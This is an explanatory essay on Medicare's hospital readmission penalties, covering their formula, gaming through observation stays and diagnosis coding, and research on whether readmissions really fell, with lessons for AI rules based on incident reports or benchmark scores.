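# What Medicare's readmission penalties suggest about AI rules tied to a few reported indicators

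## The hospital program and the question it raises for AI rules

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) cuts Medicare payments to US hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. Medicare is the federal public insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Since October 2012, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has compared hospitals' readmission rates for a short list of conditions and cut payments to those that do worse than comparable hospitals, now by as much as 3 percent. Reported readmissions fell, but health researchers still disagree about whether the penalties caused the decline and whether some patients died because hospitals were trying not to readmit them. The same design, which ties money to one reported number, is an obvious option for artificial intelligence (AI) rules, where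 the number might be a count of accidents or a score on a safety test.

CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* defines a readmission as an unplanned inpatient stay within 30 days of leaving hospital. A return counts whether the patient goes to the same hospital or another acute care hospital, and whatever the second diagnosis is. If a man goes home after pneumonia and is admitted two weeks later with a broken hip, that counts as a pneumonia readmission. Observation stays, in which a patient occupies a hospital bed, perhaps overnight, but the hospital bills the care as outpatient, do not count.

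### Why Medicare wanted fewer readmissions

Readmissions were common and expensive. Jencks, Williams and Coleman (2009), in *Rehospitalizations among patients in the Medicare fee-for-service program*, examined claims for nearly 11.9 million people who had left hospital in 2003 and 2004, and found that 19.6 percent were readmitted within 30 days. They estimated that only about a tenth of readmissions were planned and that the rest cost $17.4 billion in 2004. Medicare paid hospitals a total of $103 billion that year, according to KFF Health News' *Up to One-Fifth of Medicare Beneficiaries Are Readmitted to Hospitals*. Half of the patients readmitted within 30 days of a non-surgical stay had no bill for a visit to a doctor's office in between, which suggested that follow-up visits might prevent some readmissions.

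The way Medicare paid hospitals was part of the explanation. A hospital received a set sum for each stay, based on the diagnosis, and another if the patient came back. It got nothing extra for a follow-up phone call, or for lending a heart patient scales and a blood pressure cuff. The set sum also favoured short stays, so a doctor in doubt had some reason to send the patient home early despite a higher risk of return. This explanation comes from *Payment policy for inpatient readmissions* (2007), a chapter by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. The commission also collected evidence that hospitals could do better. In Philadelphia, nurses who met high-risk patients on the ward and then visited them at home cut readmissions by 45 percent over 24 weeks.

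Nobody knew how many returns hospitals could prevent, though. MedPAC tested commercial software that flagged 76 percent of 30-day returns as potentially preventable, but warned that even best practice would not avoid all of those. In *Medicare Hospital Readmissions*, a briefing for Congress, Stone and Hoffman (2010) reported no consensus on how to tell an avoidable readmission from an unavoidable one. Some readmissions are good care because the patient is ill again and needs a bed. HRRP counts those along with the failures of care, which causes most of the later trouble in interpreting the program.

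### From published rates to penalties

MedPAC had suggested that CMS first publish each hospital's rate, so that CMS had time to refine the measurement and hospitals had a chance to improve. After a year or two, CMS would start paying less to hospitals with high rates. The program roughly followed this plan. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) covers the program's first decade. The latest changes appear in MHA's *CMS Releases FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*, a hospital association's notice to its members, and in CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

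| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2009 | CMS begins publishing hospitals' readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia |
| March 2010 | HRRP becomes law as part of the Affordable Care Act |
| October 2012 | First penalties, for the same three conditions, up to 1 percent of base inpatient payments |
| October 2013 | Maximum rises to 2 percent; CMS excludes more planned returns from the count |
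| October 2014 | Maximum rises to 3 percent; chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease) and planned hip and knee replacement join the list |
| October 2015 | CMS widens the pneumonia group, more than doubling the number of cases in it |
| October 2016 | Coronary bypass surgery joins the list |
| October 2018 | CMS starts comparing each hospital with others that treat a similar share of low-income patients |
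| October 2026 | Penalties start to cover patients in Medicare Advantage (the privately run version of Medicare) and to rest on two years of data instead of three |
| October 2029 | Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, starts to count towards penalties |

The penalties are based on past hospital stays. The cuts of October 2012 depended on stays between July 2008 and June 2011, and more than half of that period had passed before the law existed. So a researcher who asks whether hospitals changed their behaviour "when the program began" has to choose between 2009, when rates became public, 2010, when the law passed, and 2012, when hospitals first lost money. The choice can alter the answer. The way readmissions were counted also changed, most of all in 2015, when the definition of a pneumonia readmission became broader.

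The program penalized 2,334 hospitals for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). That is about 80 percent of the hospitals it covers, up from 78 percent a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). Most of the cuts are small. In fiscal 2018, the average penalty was $217,000, and nearly half of the penalized hospitals lost less than 0.5 percent of their base payments, according to MedPAC.

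### What researchers dispute

People who argue about HRRP often conflate the claims that readmissions fell, that the penalties caused the fall, and that more patients died as a result. Researchers broadly agree that reported readmissions fell, but they contest the other two claims. Gupta and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the program might have increased deaths among heart failure patients. MedPAC, which Congress had told to examine the program, concluded in 2018 that the penalties explained part of the fall and had not raised deaths on balance, though the commission was judging a policy it had recommended ten years before. If readmissions were falling anyway and the penalties caused no deaths, HRRP was mostly an accounting burden for hospitals. If the penalties caused the fall, and part of it came from hospitals not admitting patients who needed a bed, the program did harm while reported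 readmission rates improved.

### The terms, with an example of each

A hospital might discharge 100 heart failure patients in a year, of whom 22 are readmitted within 30 days. An *indicator* is the reported number on which a penalty depends. Here it is the 22 readmissions relative to the number CMS estimates an average hospital would have had with the same patients. Medicare uses this indicator as a proxy for what it wants to reduce, which is avoidable illness after discharge.

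*Hidden harm* is harm that rises, or fails to fall, while the indicator improves. Suppose one of the 22 comes to the emergency department on day 12, short of breath. The doctor knows that management is watching readmissions, adjusts the patient's pills and sends the patient home, and the patient dies on day 15. The hospital now reports 21 readmissions, which looks like an improvement. MedPAC notes that some people have worried about such cases, but we need mortality data to find out whether they happen often enough to matter.

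*Gaming* means improving the indicator without reducing the harm it stands for. The same breathless patient might spend two nights in the hospital under observation. The care could be identical to an inpatient stay, but the hospital would bill it differently and it would not count as a readmission. Stone and Hoffman pointed out this loophole in September 2010, two years before the first penalty.

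*Effort diversion* means moving work from unmeasured outcomes to measured ones, which requires no trickery. Suppose the hospital employs two nurses to call patients after discharge, one for heart failure and one for stroke. Because stroke is not on the HRRP list, the manager assigns both nurses to heart failure. Heart failure patients really do better, but stroke patients, who no longer get calls, may do worse.

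One defence is a *balancing measure*, a second indicator that is tracked or penalised with the first and should worsen if the first is improved at its expense. Medicare has something similar in a separate scheme, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, in which CMS scores hospitals on deaths within 30 days for several of the conditions on the HRRP list. A hospital that kept readmissions down by turning away people in danger should see its death rate rise. How much protection this gives depends on the relative size of the penalties, and MedPAC noted in 2018 that Medicare's readmission penalties were large relative to its penalties for deaths.

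*Risk adjustment* corrects a rate for how ill the patients were, using their recorded diagnoses. MedPAC gave 15-day readmission rates for heart failure of 9.7 percent at the mildest of four levels of severity and 16.3 percent at the most severe. A hospital with 1,000 of the mildest cases should therefore expect about 97 readmissions, and a hospital with 1,000 of the most severe about 163. If each has 130, their raw rates are the same, but the first hospital has done worse than expected and the second better. Because the correction relies on recorded diagnoses, a hospital that records more of its patients' illnesses will appear to have sicker patients, whether or not it does.

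Researchers often test whether a penalty caused a change by using an *interrupted time series*, which checks whether a trend changed when the policy began. Suppose readmissions were falling by 0.1 percentage points a year before 2010 and by 0.5 points a year afterwards. The faster decline suggests that the law had an effect, but anything else that started in 2010 could also have caused it. According to MedPAC, Medicare sent in auditors that year to challenge short hospital stays as medically unnecessary, and hospitals responded by admitting fewer of the milder cases. This changed the mix of admitted patients, and so how likely the average patient was to be readmitted or die.

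A *difference-in-differences* study avoids some of this by comparing the change in a group exposed to the policy with the change in a group that was not. If readmissions fell by 3 points at hospitals under HRRP and by 2 points at critical access hospitals, the small rural ones that the program leaves out, the method would attribute the 1-point difference to HRRP. That is right only if readmissions would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and if the policy had no effect on the comparison group. The second condition is doubtful for some possible comparison groups. Readmissions also fell among privately insured patients, and MedPAC could not say whether this had other causes or whether hospitals had started handling every patient's discharge more carefully. If they had, a study that used private patients for comparison would underestimate the program's effect.

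### Why AI rules raise the same question

An AI *incident report* is a developer's or operator's notice to an authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, a defined harm. For example, a driverless taxi company might report that one of its cars knocked down a cyclist. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. It might contain 1,000 requests for help with a crime, with a system's score being the share it refuses.

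Numbers like these would appeal to a legislator because an inspector cannot sit in on millions of chatbot conversations, just as Medicare could not put an official at every bedside. A count or a score is easier to collect. It lets the authority compare companies and set a penalty threshold that a court can check. It also leaves each company free to choose how to improve, which is attractive when the technology changes faster than the law. The European Union and California already require some developers to report serious incidents, so regulators have a source for some of the data.

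The analogy is imperfect, because an AI incident count has even more room to mislead than the hospital indicator. CMS calculates readmissions from claims data, as HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) explains for the new sepsis measure. Those claims are largely the bills that hospitals send to get paid. A hospital can relabel a stay, but it can hardly conceal one without giving up the payment. An incident report exists only if somebody at the company decides that an event qualifies and writes it up, and once a penalty depends on the number of reports, each one counts against the company.

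Anyone drafting or judging such a rule can start with the text of the penalty and work out what behaviour it rewards, which may not be what its drafters intended. If the indicator improves, the next step is to check whether the gain is real and whether the penalty contributed to it. The last step is to look for hidden harm in records that the indicator does not draw on. Hospitals offer more than a decade of data for practising these checks, while AI rules so far offer very little, so it makes sense to work through the hospital evidence first and then apply the same checks to incident counts and benchmark scores.

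## Working out what a penalty rewards

The HRRP penalty is capped at 3 percent of payments, and most hospitals lose far less than that. But under the program's formula, a hospital that already has too many readmissions loses tens of thousands of dollars for each additional one. The average penalty is therefore a poor guide to how strong the incentive is. The incentive depends on how much a hospital's penalty changes with one readmission more or fewer, which anyone can work out from the text of the rule before it takes effect.

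### The HRRP formula

In the program's original form, CMS works out a charge for each condition on the list, adds up the charges and divides by the hospital's total base payments:

**penalty share = sum over conditions of [max(0, excess ratio − 1) × payments for that condition] ÷ total base payments**

The excess ratio is the hospital's readmissions divided by the number CMS expects, so a ratio of 1.05 means 5 percent more than expected. Because of the "max", a ratio below 1 adds nothing to the penalty. Base payments exclude supplements such as those for training doctors. They make up about 80 percent of what Medicare pays the average hospital for inpatient care, according to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta 2020). CMS takes the resulting penalty, capped at 3 percent, off its base payment for every stay in the year, whatever the patient came in for.

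Take an invented hospital with $100 million in base payments over the measured period, and suppose that it treats three of the listed conditions.

| Condition | Base payments | Excess ratio | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | $6 million | 1.05 | $300,000 |
| Heart attack | $4 million | 1.02 | $80,000 |
| Heart failure | $8 million | 0.90 | $0 |

The charges come to $380,000, so the hospital loses 0.38 percent of its base payments. It gets no credit for heart failure, where it does much better than average. A credit on the same scale would be worth $800,000, and the hospital would pay nothing. As Gupta points out, the lack of credit gives managers a reason to leave strong departments alone and concentrate on weak ones.

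### The price of one readmission

Suppose the $6 million for pneumonia consists of 600 stays at $10,000 each, and CMS expects 17 percent of them, or 102, to lead to a readmission. If the hospital has 103 readmissions, its excess ratio is 103/102, or about 1.0098, and the charge is 0.0098 times $6 million. The one extra readmission costs the hospital about $59,000, roughly six times what Medicare paid for the original stay.

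The multiplier arises because the formula applies the percentage excess to the payments for all 600 stays. One readmission is 1/102 of the expected number, so it costs the hospital 1/102 of the payments for 600 stays, which is the price of about 5.9 stays. The number of stays cancels out:

**cost of one excess readmission = payment per stay ÷ expected readmission rate**

The multiplier is thus one divided by the readmission rate. MedPAC puts it at 5 for a condition with a 20 percent rate and 25 for one with a 4 percent rate, such as hip and knee replacement. The multiplier is five times as large for hip replacement as for heart failure because the formula divides by a smaller number, not because anyone decided that a return after hip replacement was five times as bad.

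The hospital pays the $59,000 in yearly instalments. If the 600 stays cover three years, CMS applies the penalty share to only one year's payments, so the extra readmission costs about $20,000 that year. The readmission stays in the data for the next two penalty years and costs about the same each time. Under the two-year window that began in October 2026, a hospital that remains above the threshold pays a similar total in two larger instalments.

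In practice, the penalty for each extra readmission is lower, because CMS blends the hospital's own result with the national average instead of using its actual count. The average gets more weight for smaller hospitals, which can have a bad year by chance. In MedPAC's example, a hospital with 100 admissions is expected to have 20 readmissions and has 24, but CMS's method gives it 22. The hospital therefore pays for two excess readmissions, which at $10,000 a stay and a multiplier of 5 comes to $100,000. If the blending also halved the excess at the pneumonia hospital, one more actual readmission would cost it about $29,000, or three times the price of the stay.

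There is a case for setting the penalty per readmission above the cost of a stay. Medicare pays the hospital again when a patient comes back, so the penalty has to cancel the profit on that second stay before prevention makes financial sense. It also has to cover preventive care for patients who would never have returned. If a nurse's home visits cost $500 a patient and prevent one readmission for every 20 patients visited, each prevented readmission costs $10,000. But dividing by the readmission rate is unrelated to either the profit or the cost of prevention. MedPAC thinks the incentive points in the right direction but may be too large in some cases, and warns that larger multipliers bring a greater risk of distorting clinical decisions.

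The mistake, if it is one, is hard to undo because the formula is in the statute and only Congress can change it. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, also rules out administrative or judicial review of the method. In 2013 MedPAC suggested dropping the multiplier, but it was still in the formula when the commission reported again in 2018.

What an extra readmission costs a hospital also depends on how close the hospital is to the penalty threshold and the cap. The hospital in the table could let its heart failure readmissions rise by a tenth without paying anything. A hospital already at the 3 percent cap would pay nothing more for extra readmissions, although Gupta found that fewer than 5 percent of hospitals reached the cap in 2015. The financial pressure is on hospitals between the threshold and the cap, and on those so near the threshold that they can't tell whether they will be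 penalized.

### A target that moves

Hospitals cannot tell what the penalty rewards partly because its threshold is relative. The 1 in the formula stands for the average hospital, so if every hospital halved its readmissions, every excess ratio and penalty would stay the same. The pneumonia hospital would then have 51 expected readmissions. Being 5 percent over would mean two or three excess readmissions instead of five, but the penalty would still be $300,000, so each excess readmission would cost nearly $118,000. An appendix to MedPAC (2013) uses algebra to show why the penalty does not shrink when readmission rates fall.

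About half of hospitals will therefore fail on each condition, however good the average becomes, and failing on one is enough for a penalty. If results on the six conditions were unrelated, 98 percent of hospitals would fail on at least one. The real share is lower because hospitals that do well on one condition often do well on others, and because CMS ignores any condition for which a hospital has fewer than 25 cases. MedPAC reports that in 2017, 15 percent of hospitals avoided a penalty by beating the average on every condition CMS could measure, and another 7 percent had too few cases of every condition.

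The totals are therefore a bad measure of how well the program is working. MedPAC (2012) calculated that the first penalties would fall on 67 percent of hospitals and take 0.24 percent of total payments. In 2018 the program penalized 81 percent of hospitals and took $556 million, or about 0.3 percent, up from $526 million the year before. Reported readmissions fell over those years, while the penalty cap rose and the list of conditions got longer. The small rise that Pifer Parduhn reports for fiscal 2027 is likewise compatible with better care, worse care or no change.

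A relative target has two advantages. A bad flu winter can raise readmissions at every hospital without raising any hospital's ratio, and the regulator does not have to guess what rate is achievable. The drawbacks are that a hospital cannot know in advance what rate it has to reach, and that hospitals get no relief from penalties if they all improve together. An AI rule that covered only three or four large developers would have a further problem, because one company's bad year could move the standard for all the others.

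Comparing every hospital with the same average also penalized those with poorer patients, who return to hospital more often for reasons that hospitals only partly control. Since fiscal 2019, CMS has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their Medicare patients who also qualify for full benefits under Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes. It now compares each hospital's excess ratio with the median of its group instead of with 1. DataGen (2025), a health data company, gives the example of a hospital with $6 million in heart attack payments, an excess ratio of 1.0432 and a peer group median of 1.0233. Its penalty is $119,400, compared with $259,200 under the old method.

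MedPAC's *Update on Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2015) had simulated a similar change, sorting hospitals into tenths by their share of low-income patients. With one national target, the average penalty was 0.15 percent in the tenth with the fewest such patients and 1.11 percent in the tenth with the most. With a separate target for each tenth, the figures were 0.35 and 0.81 percent. The overall average was 0.50 percent either way. The actual reform also moved penalties from some hospitals to others, because the law requires CMS to scale the results so that Medicare pays hospitals about as much in total as it would have without peer groups. In a group with a median below 1, a hospital can now do better than the national average and still be penalized.

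### Patients who die

CMS's readmission measure covers patients who left hospital alive. When MedPAC calculated readmission rates with criteria like CMS's, it kept those who died within 30 days in the population. A patient who dies at home on day 10 without being readmitted therefore counts the same as one who recovers. If he would otherwise have been readmitted, his death saves the hospital in the pneumonia example up to $59,000.

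Nothing in the formula offsets the pressure on a doctor who is unsure whether the patient needs a bed, though this does not mean that anyone at the hospital wants the patient to die. Other boundaries create smaller oddities. A return on day 31 carries no penalty. A second return within the same 30 days adds no penalty either because, as Gupta explains, CMS penalizes the chance that a patient returns at all, not the number of returns. Data on hospitals' behavior are needed to tell whether they exploited any of these gaps.

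Medicare does penalize deaths, but less heavily, through Hospital Value-Based Purchasing. That program withholds 2 percent of base payments and pays all of it back to hospitals according to their scores. Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care* (2026) lists the measures, which fall into four domains, each worth a quarter of the score. In one domain, five of the six measures cover deaths, each from a different condition, so deaths account for about 0.4 percent of base payments. For the hospital with $100 million in base payments, that is about $400,000, compared with up to $3 million for readmissions.

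The comparison is rough, because few hospitals come near the 3 percent cap, and a hospital with a high total score under value-based purchasing gets back more than Medicare withheld. Another difference may matter as much. Value-based purchasing lets a hospital make up for a bad result on one measure with a good result on another. If too many of its pneumonia patients die, it can recover the points with better patient ratings, which cover the cleanliness and quiet of the wards among other things. HRRP doesn't let a hospital offset excess readmissions this way.

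### Effort diversion and distorted measures

Economists studied this kind of problem well before HRRP. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers someone who divides their effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for a measured task takes effort away from the others. The best reward for one task therefore depends on how well the employer can measure the rest, and sometimes it is best to offer none. In the paper's best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, so a flat salary could do less damage.

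The earlier example of a hospital that moves its stroke nurse to heart failure shows how this works. Suppose each of the two nurses has 20 hours a week for calls, and that for either condition the first 20 hours prevent four readmissions a month and the next 20 prevent one more. The nurses prevent eight readmissions a month with one on each condition, but only five if both work on heart failure. Moving the stroke nurse therefore reduces heart failure readmissions, which the indicator measures, by one a month but increases total readmissions by three.

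The result holds only if the tasks compete with each other. If the hospital instead buys software that reminds every patient to take their pills, stroke patients benefit too. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing up jobs so that no one is responsible for both measurable and unmeasurable tasks. In the hospital, that would mean giving stroke patients a nurse whom the heart failure team could not borrow.

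Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, dealt with a different weakness, which is that an indicator can track an outcome closely and still be a bad basis for payment. A thermometer tracks fever well, but a nurse paid for lower readings could dip it in cold water. In Baker's analysis, the incentive should be weaker when the actions that improve the indicator are less likely to improve the outcome too. The person being paid usually knows more about those actions than the person who sets the pay. A legislator who picks an indicator because it correlated with harm in past data has therefore checked the wrong thing, since the data come from a time when nobody had a reason to improve the indicator without reducing the harm.

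Two well-known "laws" make related points, and their original wording is more careful than the popular version. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy, where relationships that had held for years failed once the authorities relied on them. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who evaluated social programs, wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will attract corruption and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

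Goodhart described a loss of information, in which the number stops meaning what it used to mean. Campbell also said that the underlying activity may get worse, which should concern a regulator much more. Both described tendencies, but neither gave a way to tell when a penalty will do more harm than good.

### A model of gaming

A small model gives one condition. Suppose that a regulator penalizes a driverless taxi company for incident reports, so that the company saves money whenever the number falls. The company can reduce it through real effort, *a*, such as better braking. It can also reduce it through gaming, *g*, such as classifying more collisions as too minor to report. Each unit of either improves the indicator by one and saves the company *p*. Both become harder as the company does more of them, so real effort costs *a*²/2 and gaming costs *cg*²/2, where a low *c* means that gaming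 is easy. The company chooses *a* and *g* to maximize

**p(a + g) − a²/2 − cg²/2**

The company keeps adding real effort until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which happens at *a = p*. The same reasoning for gaming gives *g = p/c*. If *c* is 0.5, the company does twice as much gaming as real improvement.

The public gains from real effort and may lose from gaming. If engineers never hear about minor collisions, for example, they may not find the fault that later causes a major one. Let each unit of gaming do harm *k*, so that the true benefit is *a − kg*. Substituting the company's choices gives

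**true benefit = p(1 − k/c)**

which is negative whenever *k* is greater than *c*. The indicator, meanwhile, improves by *p*(1 + 1/*c*), which is always positive and does not contain *k* at all. With *c* = 0.5 and *p* = 1, the results are as follows.

| | Mildly harmful gaming (*k* = 0.2) | Very harmful gaming (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort | 1 | 1 |
| Gaming | 2 | 2 |
| Improvement in the indicator | 3 | 3 |
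| True benefit | 0.6 | −1 |

A regulator who saw only incident reports would see an improvement of 3 in both columns. In the left-hand column, the indicator exaggerates a real gain, which is Goodhart's problem. In the right-hand column, the penalty leaves the public worse off, as Campbell feared, and doubling the penalty *p* doubles the damage.

Even in the left-hand column, a penalty can be too large. The company spends 1.5 on real effort and gaming combined to produce a benefit of 0.6. Counting those costs, the best value of *p* is (*c − k*)/(1 + *c*), or 0.2 here, and anything above 0.4 does more harm than good. If gaming were impossible, the best value would be 1. This is a simple case of Baker's conclusion that a regulator with a worse indicator should attach less money to it.

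Audits would raise *c*. If they made gaming four times as costly, *c* would be 2, the company would game by only 0.5, and the true benefit when gaming is very harmful would rise from −1 to +0.5. The regulator could also lower *k* by choosing an indicator that companies can game only in harmless ways.

The model treats every unit of gaming as equally harmful, a crude assumption that matters for HRRP. In practice, people probably start with harmless kinds, such as relabelling, and turn to worse ones as the pressure increases. A modest penalty could therefore do some good and a large one could do harm, which is another reason to worry about a multiplier that nobody chose.

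### Surgeon report cards and the four-hour target

Two earlier health policies show how much depends on *k* and *c*. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states imposed no fines, but a surgeon with a high death rate risked losing patients. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that risk-adjusted deaths in New York fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992.

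A surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by declining the sickest patients. Risk adjustment should remove the reward for declining them, but surgeons can see risks that the recorded diagnoses miss. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) detected this kind of selection by looking at all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so they could not make the results look better by turning patients away. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994.

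Surgery shifted from sicker towards healthier patients in the two states. Hospitals and patients became better matched, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The study concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run. The shift fits what surgeons reported in a Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. In the model, *c* was low because turning down a risky patient takes no effort and is easy to justify, and *k* was high because some of those patients needed the operation.

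England's four-hour target looked at least as easy to distort. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, though the government later lowered the figure to 95 percent. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how hospitals gamed the target by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside, so that the clock would not start, and by bringing in extra staff for the period when officials were measuring.

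Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the target affected patients. Many more left the emergency department just before the four-hour mark than a smooth pattern of waiting times would produce. From the size of this spike, the economists estimated how long the affected patients would have waited without the target and what would have happened to them. Waits fell by 19 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and treatment in the emergency department and admitted more people to the wards, some of them presumably to meet the target. Deaths among the affected patients fell by 14 percent. The gains followed the shorter waits more closely than the additional admissions, so the shorter waits seem to have saved lives.

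This evidence is less direct than the evidence on report cards because the target covered all of England, which left no unaffected hospitals for comparison, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how waiting times would have been distributed without the target. Still, the contrast makes sense. A doctor who admitted a patient at three hours and 55 minutes to meet the target may have given that patient more care than they needed. The extra care wasted money but was unlikely to kill anyone, so *k* was low. It also used up a scarce bed, which kept *c* from being very low. And a shorter wait is good for an emergency patient in itself, whereas a surgeon's death rate can improve without any patient being better off.

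These values of *k* and *c* come from hindsight, so the two cases illustrate the condition more than they test it. But someone drafting either policy could have listed the easiest ways to improve the number and asked what each would do to a patient. The first item on the list would have been refusing sick people for report cards, and admitting people too readily for the four-hour target.

For HRRP, the same exercise gives a mixed answer. Keeping a returning patient under observation is easy and does little harm if the care is the same. Sending home a patient who needs a bed could be fatal, but hospitals have strong reasons to avoid it because it goes against doctors' training and invites lawsuits. The formula rewards both equally, along with the home visits that Congress had in mind. We can't tell from the formula how much of each hospitals did.

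## Checking whether the reported improvement is real

A hospital's readmission rate can fall because fewer patients come back, but also because the hospital records more diagnoses, bills returning patients differently or starts with a different mix of patients. Diagnosis recording, billing and patient mix all changed in the years around HRRP's introduction, and researchers have attributed much of the reported improvement to these changes. The penalties may have had little to do with the rest, since readmissions were already falling before the law passed.

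### More diagnoses on the claim form

Because risk adjustment relies on recorded diagnoses, fuller records can lower the adjusted rate by themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 heart failure patients return in each of two years. If the first year's records predict 20 returns, the adjusted rate is 20 percent. If the second year's records list more illnesses and predict 21 returns, the adjusted rate drops to about 19 percent, although just as many patients came back. The drop is a real improvement if the second year's patients were sicker, but not if their illnesses were just recorded more fully.

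In January 2011, Medicare's electronic claim form expanded to fit 25 diagnoses. The old form had room for nine, plus a tenth for the external cause of an injury. In November 2010, 81 percent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, 15 percent did, and 70 percent listed eleven or more.

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, worked out how much this mattered using 7 million admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia between 2007 and 2014. They calculated each patient's risk twice, once from every diagnosis on the previous year's claims and once from only the first nine on each claim. The two resulting readmission rates were almost identical until December 2010, then diverged.

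| Change in adjusted readmission rate, percentage points a year | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law (January 2007 to March 2010) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Between the law and the first penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| After the first penalties (October 2012 to November 2014) | −0.44 | −0.56 |

After the law passed, the decline sped up by 1.04 points a year with every diagnosis included and by 0.54 points with only nine, so the new form accounts for 48 percent of the acceleration. The nine-diagnosis figure is probably a good approximation of what the old form would have shown, because hospitals listed the diagnoses that mattered most for risk near the top both before and after the switch.

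This could have happened without any hospital gaming the program. CMS changed the form for unrelated reasons, and most hospitals switched at once. Gaming would also have been difficult, because HRRP ignores many diagnoses that appear only on the claim for the stay it is judging. It relies on claims from the year before, so a hospital would have had to exaggerate a patient's illnesses before the stay that counted. Nearly half of the faster decline would have been an artefact even if no hospital had coded dishonestly.

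The new form probably had less effect on the penalties. HRRP compares hospitals with one another, so extra diagnoses largely cancel out if every hospital records them. People judging whether the program worked were most at risk of being misled.

MedPAC accepts that fuller coding inflated the improvement, but it thinks patients were also becoming sicker, in which case some of the fall in the adjusted rate reflects better care of harder cases. It cites evidence that doesn't depend on diagnosis codes. The share of heart failure patients who went home without home health care fell from 49.1 percent in 2010 to 45.1 percent in 2017. More of them went to hospices or nursing facilities instead, and the patients' average age rose from 80.5 to 80.8. These changes are small, though, and MedPAC could not say how much of the improvement was real and how much was coding.

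Raw rates avoid the problem because they aren't adjusted for illness. Across all conditions, MedPAC's raw rate of unplanned readmissions fell from 16.7 percent in 2010 to 15.6 percent in 2016. The commission had originally reported 15.0 percent for 2016 because it left out readmissions after the fiscal year ended. For example, it missed patients who went home in late September and came back in October. Correcting this error removed about a third of the reported fall.

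### Returns that don't count as readmissions

Even a raw rate depends on what counts as a readmission. *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) counted every return to hospital, including observation stays and emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. It covered 3 million stays for the same three conditions between January 2012 and September 2015.

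Each month, readmissions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges, while emergency visits rose by 0.023 and observation stays by 0.022, so total returns went up. Over the 45 months, that adds up to about one fewer readmission, one more emergency visit and one more observation stay per 100 discharges. If better discharge planning had been keeping patients well, total returns should have fallen too.

Some of this shift may have been harmless or even good for patients, if they came back with milder problems that doctors could treat without admitting them. The study had no comparison group and began only nine months before the first penalties, so it can't show that HRRP caused the shift.

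Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, added a comparison between the three targeted conditions and others that HRRP did not cover, using a sample of 8.9 million hospital stays. They used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, so the new form can't explain their results. They then recalculated the readmission rate, counting observation stays both as returns and as first stays from which a patient might return.

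| Change in 30-day rate from before the law to after the first penalties, percentage points | Targeted conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays included | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Including observation stays cuts the fall for the targeted conditions by more than half. It also removes the apparent effect of the program, since the remaining difference of 0.10 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

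That second result depends on counting observation stays as first stays. When the researchers counted them only as returns, the targeted conditions still improved by about 0.3 percentage points more than the others. In the comparison group, about 14 percent of observation patients came back, compared with 19 percent of inpatients, and observation patients grew from 14 to 21 percent of the group. Including them therefore lowers the comparison group's rate. That is correct if hospitals would previously have admitted those patients, but not if they would have sent them home from the emergency department.

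Many of the same researchers then examined whether HRRP caused the growth in observation stays, using a difference-in-differences study of 7.2 million hospital stays (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023, *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*). Observation stays rose from 2.2 to 4.0 percent of stays for the targeted conditions, and from 4.2 to 5.8 percent for other conditions that hospitals mostly treat as inpatient cases. After the penalties began, the share grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the targeted conditions, or about half a point over two years.

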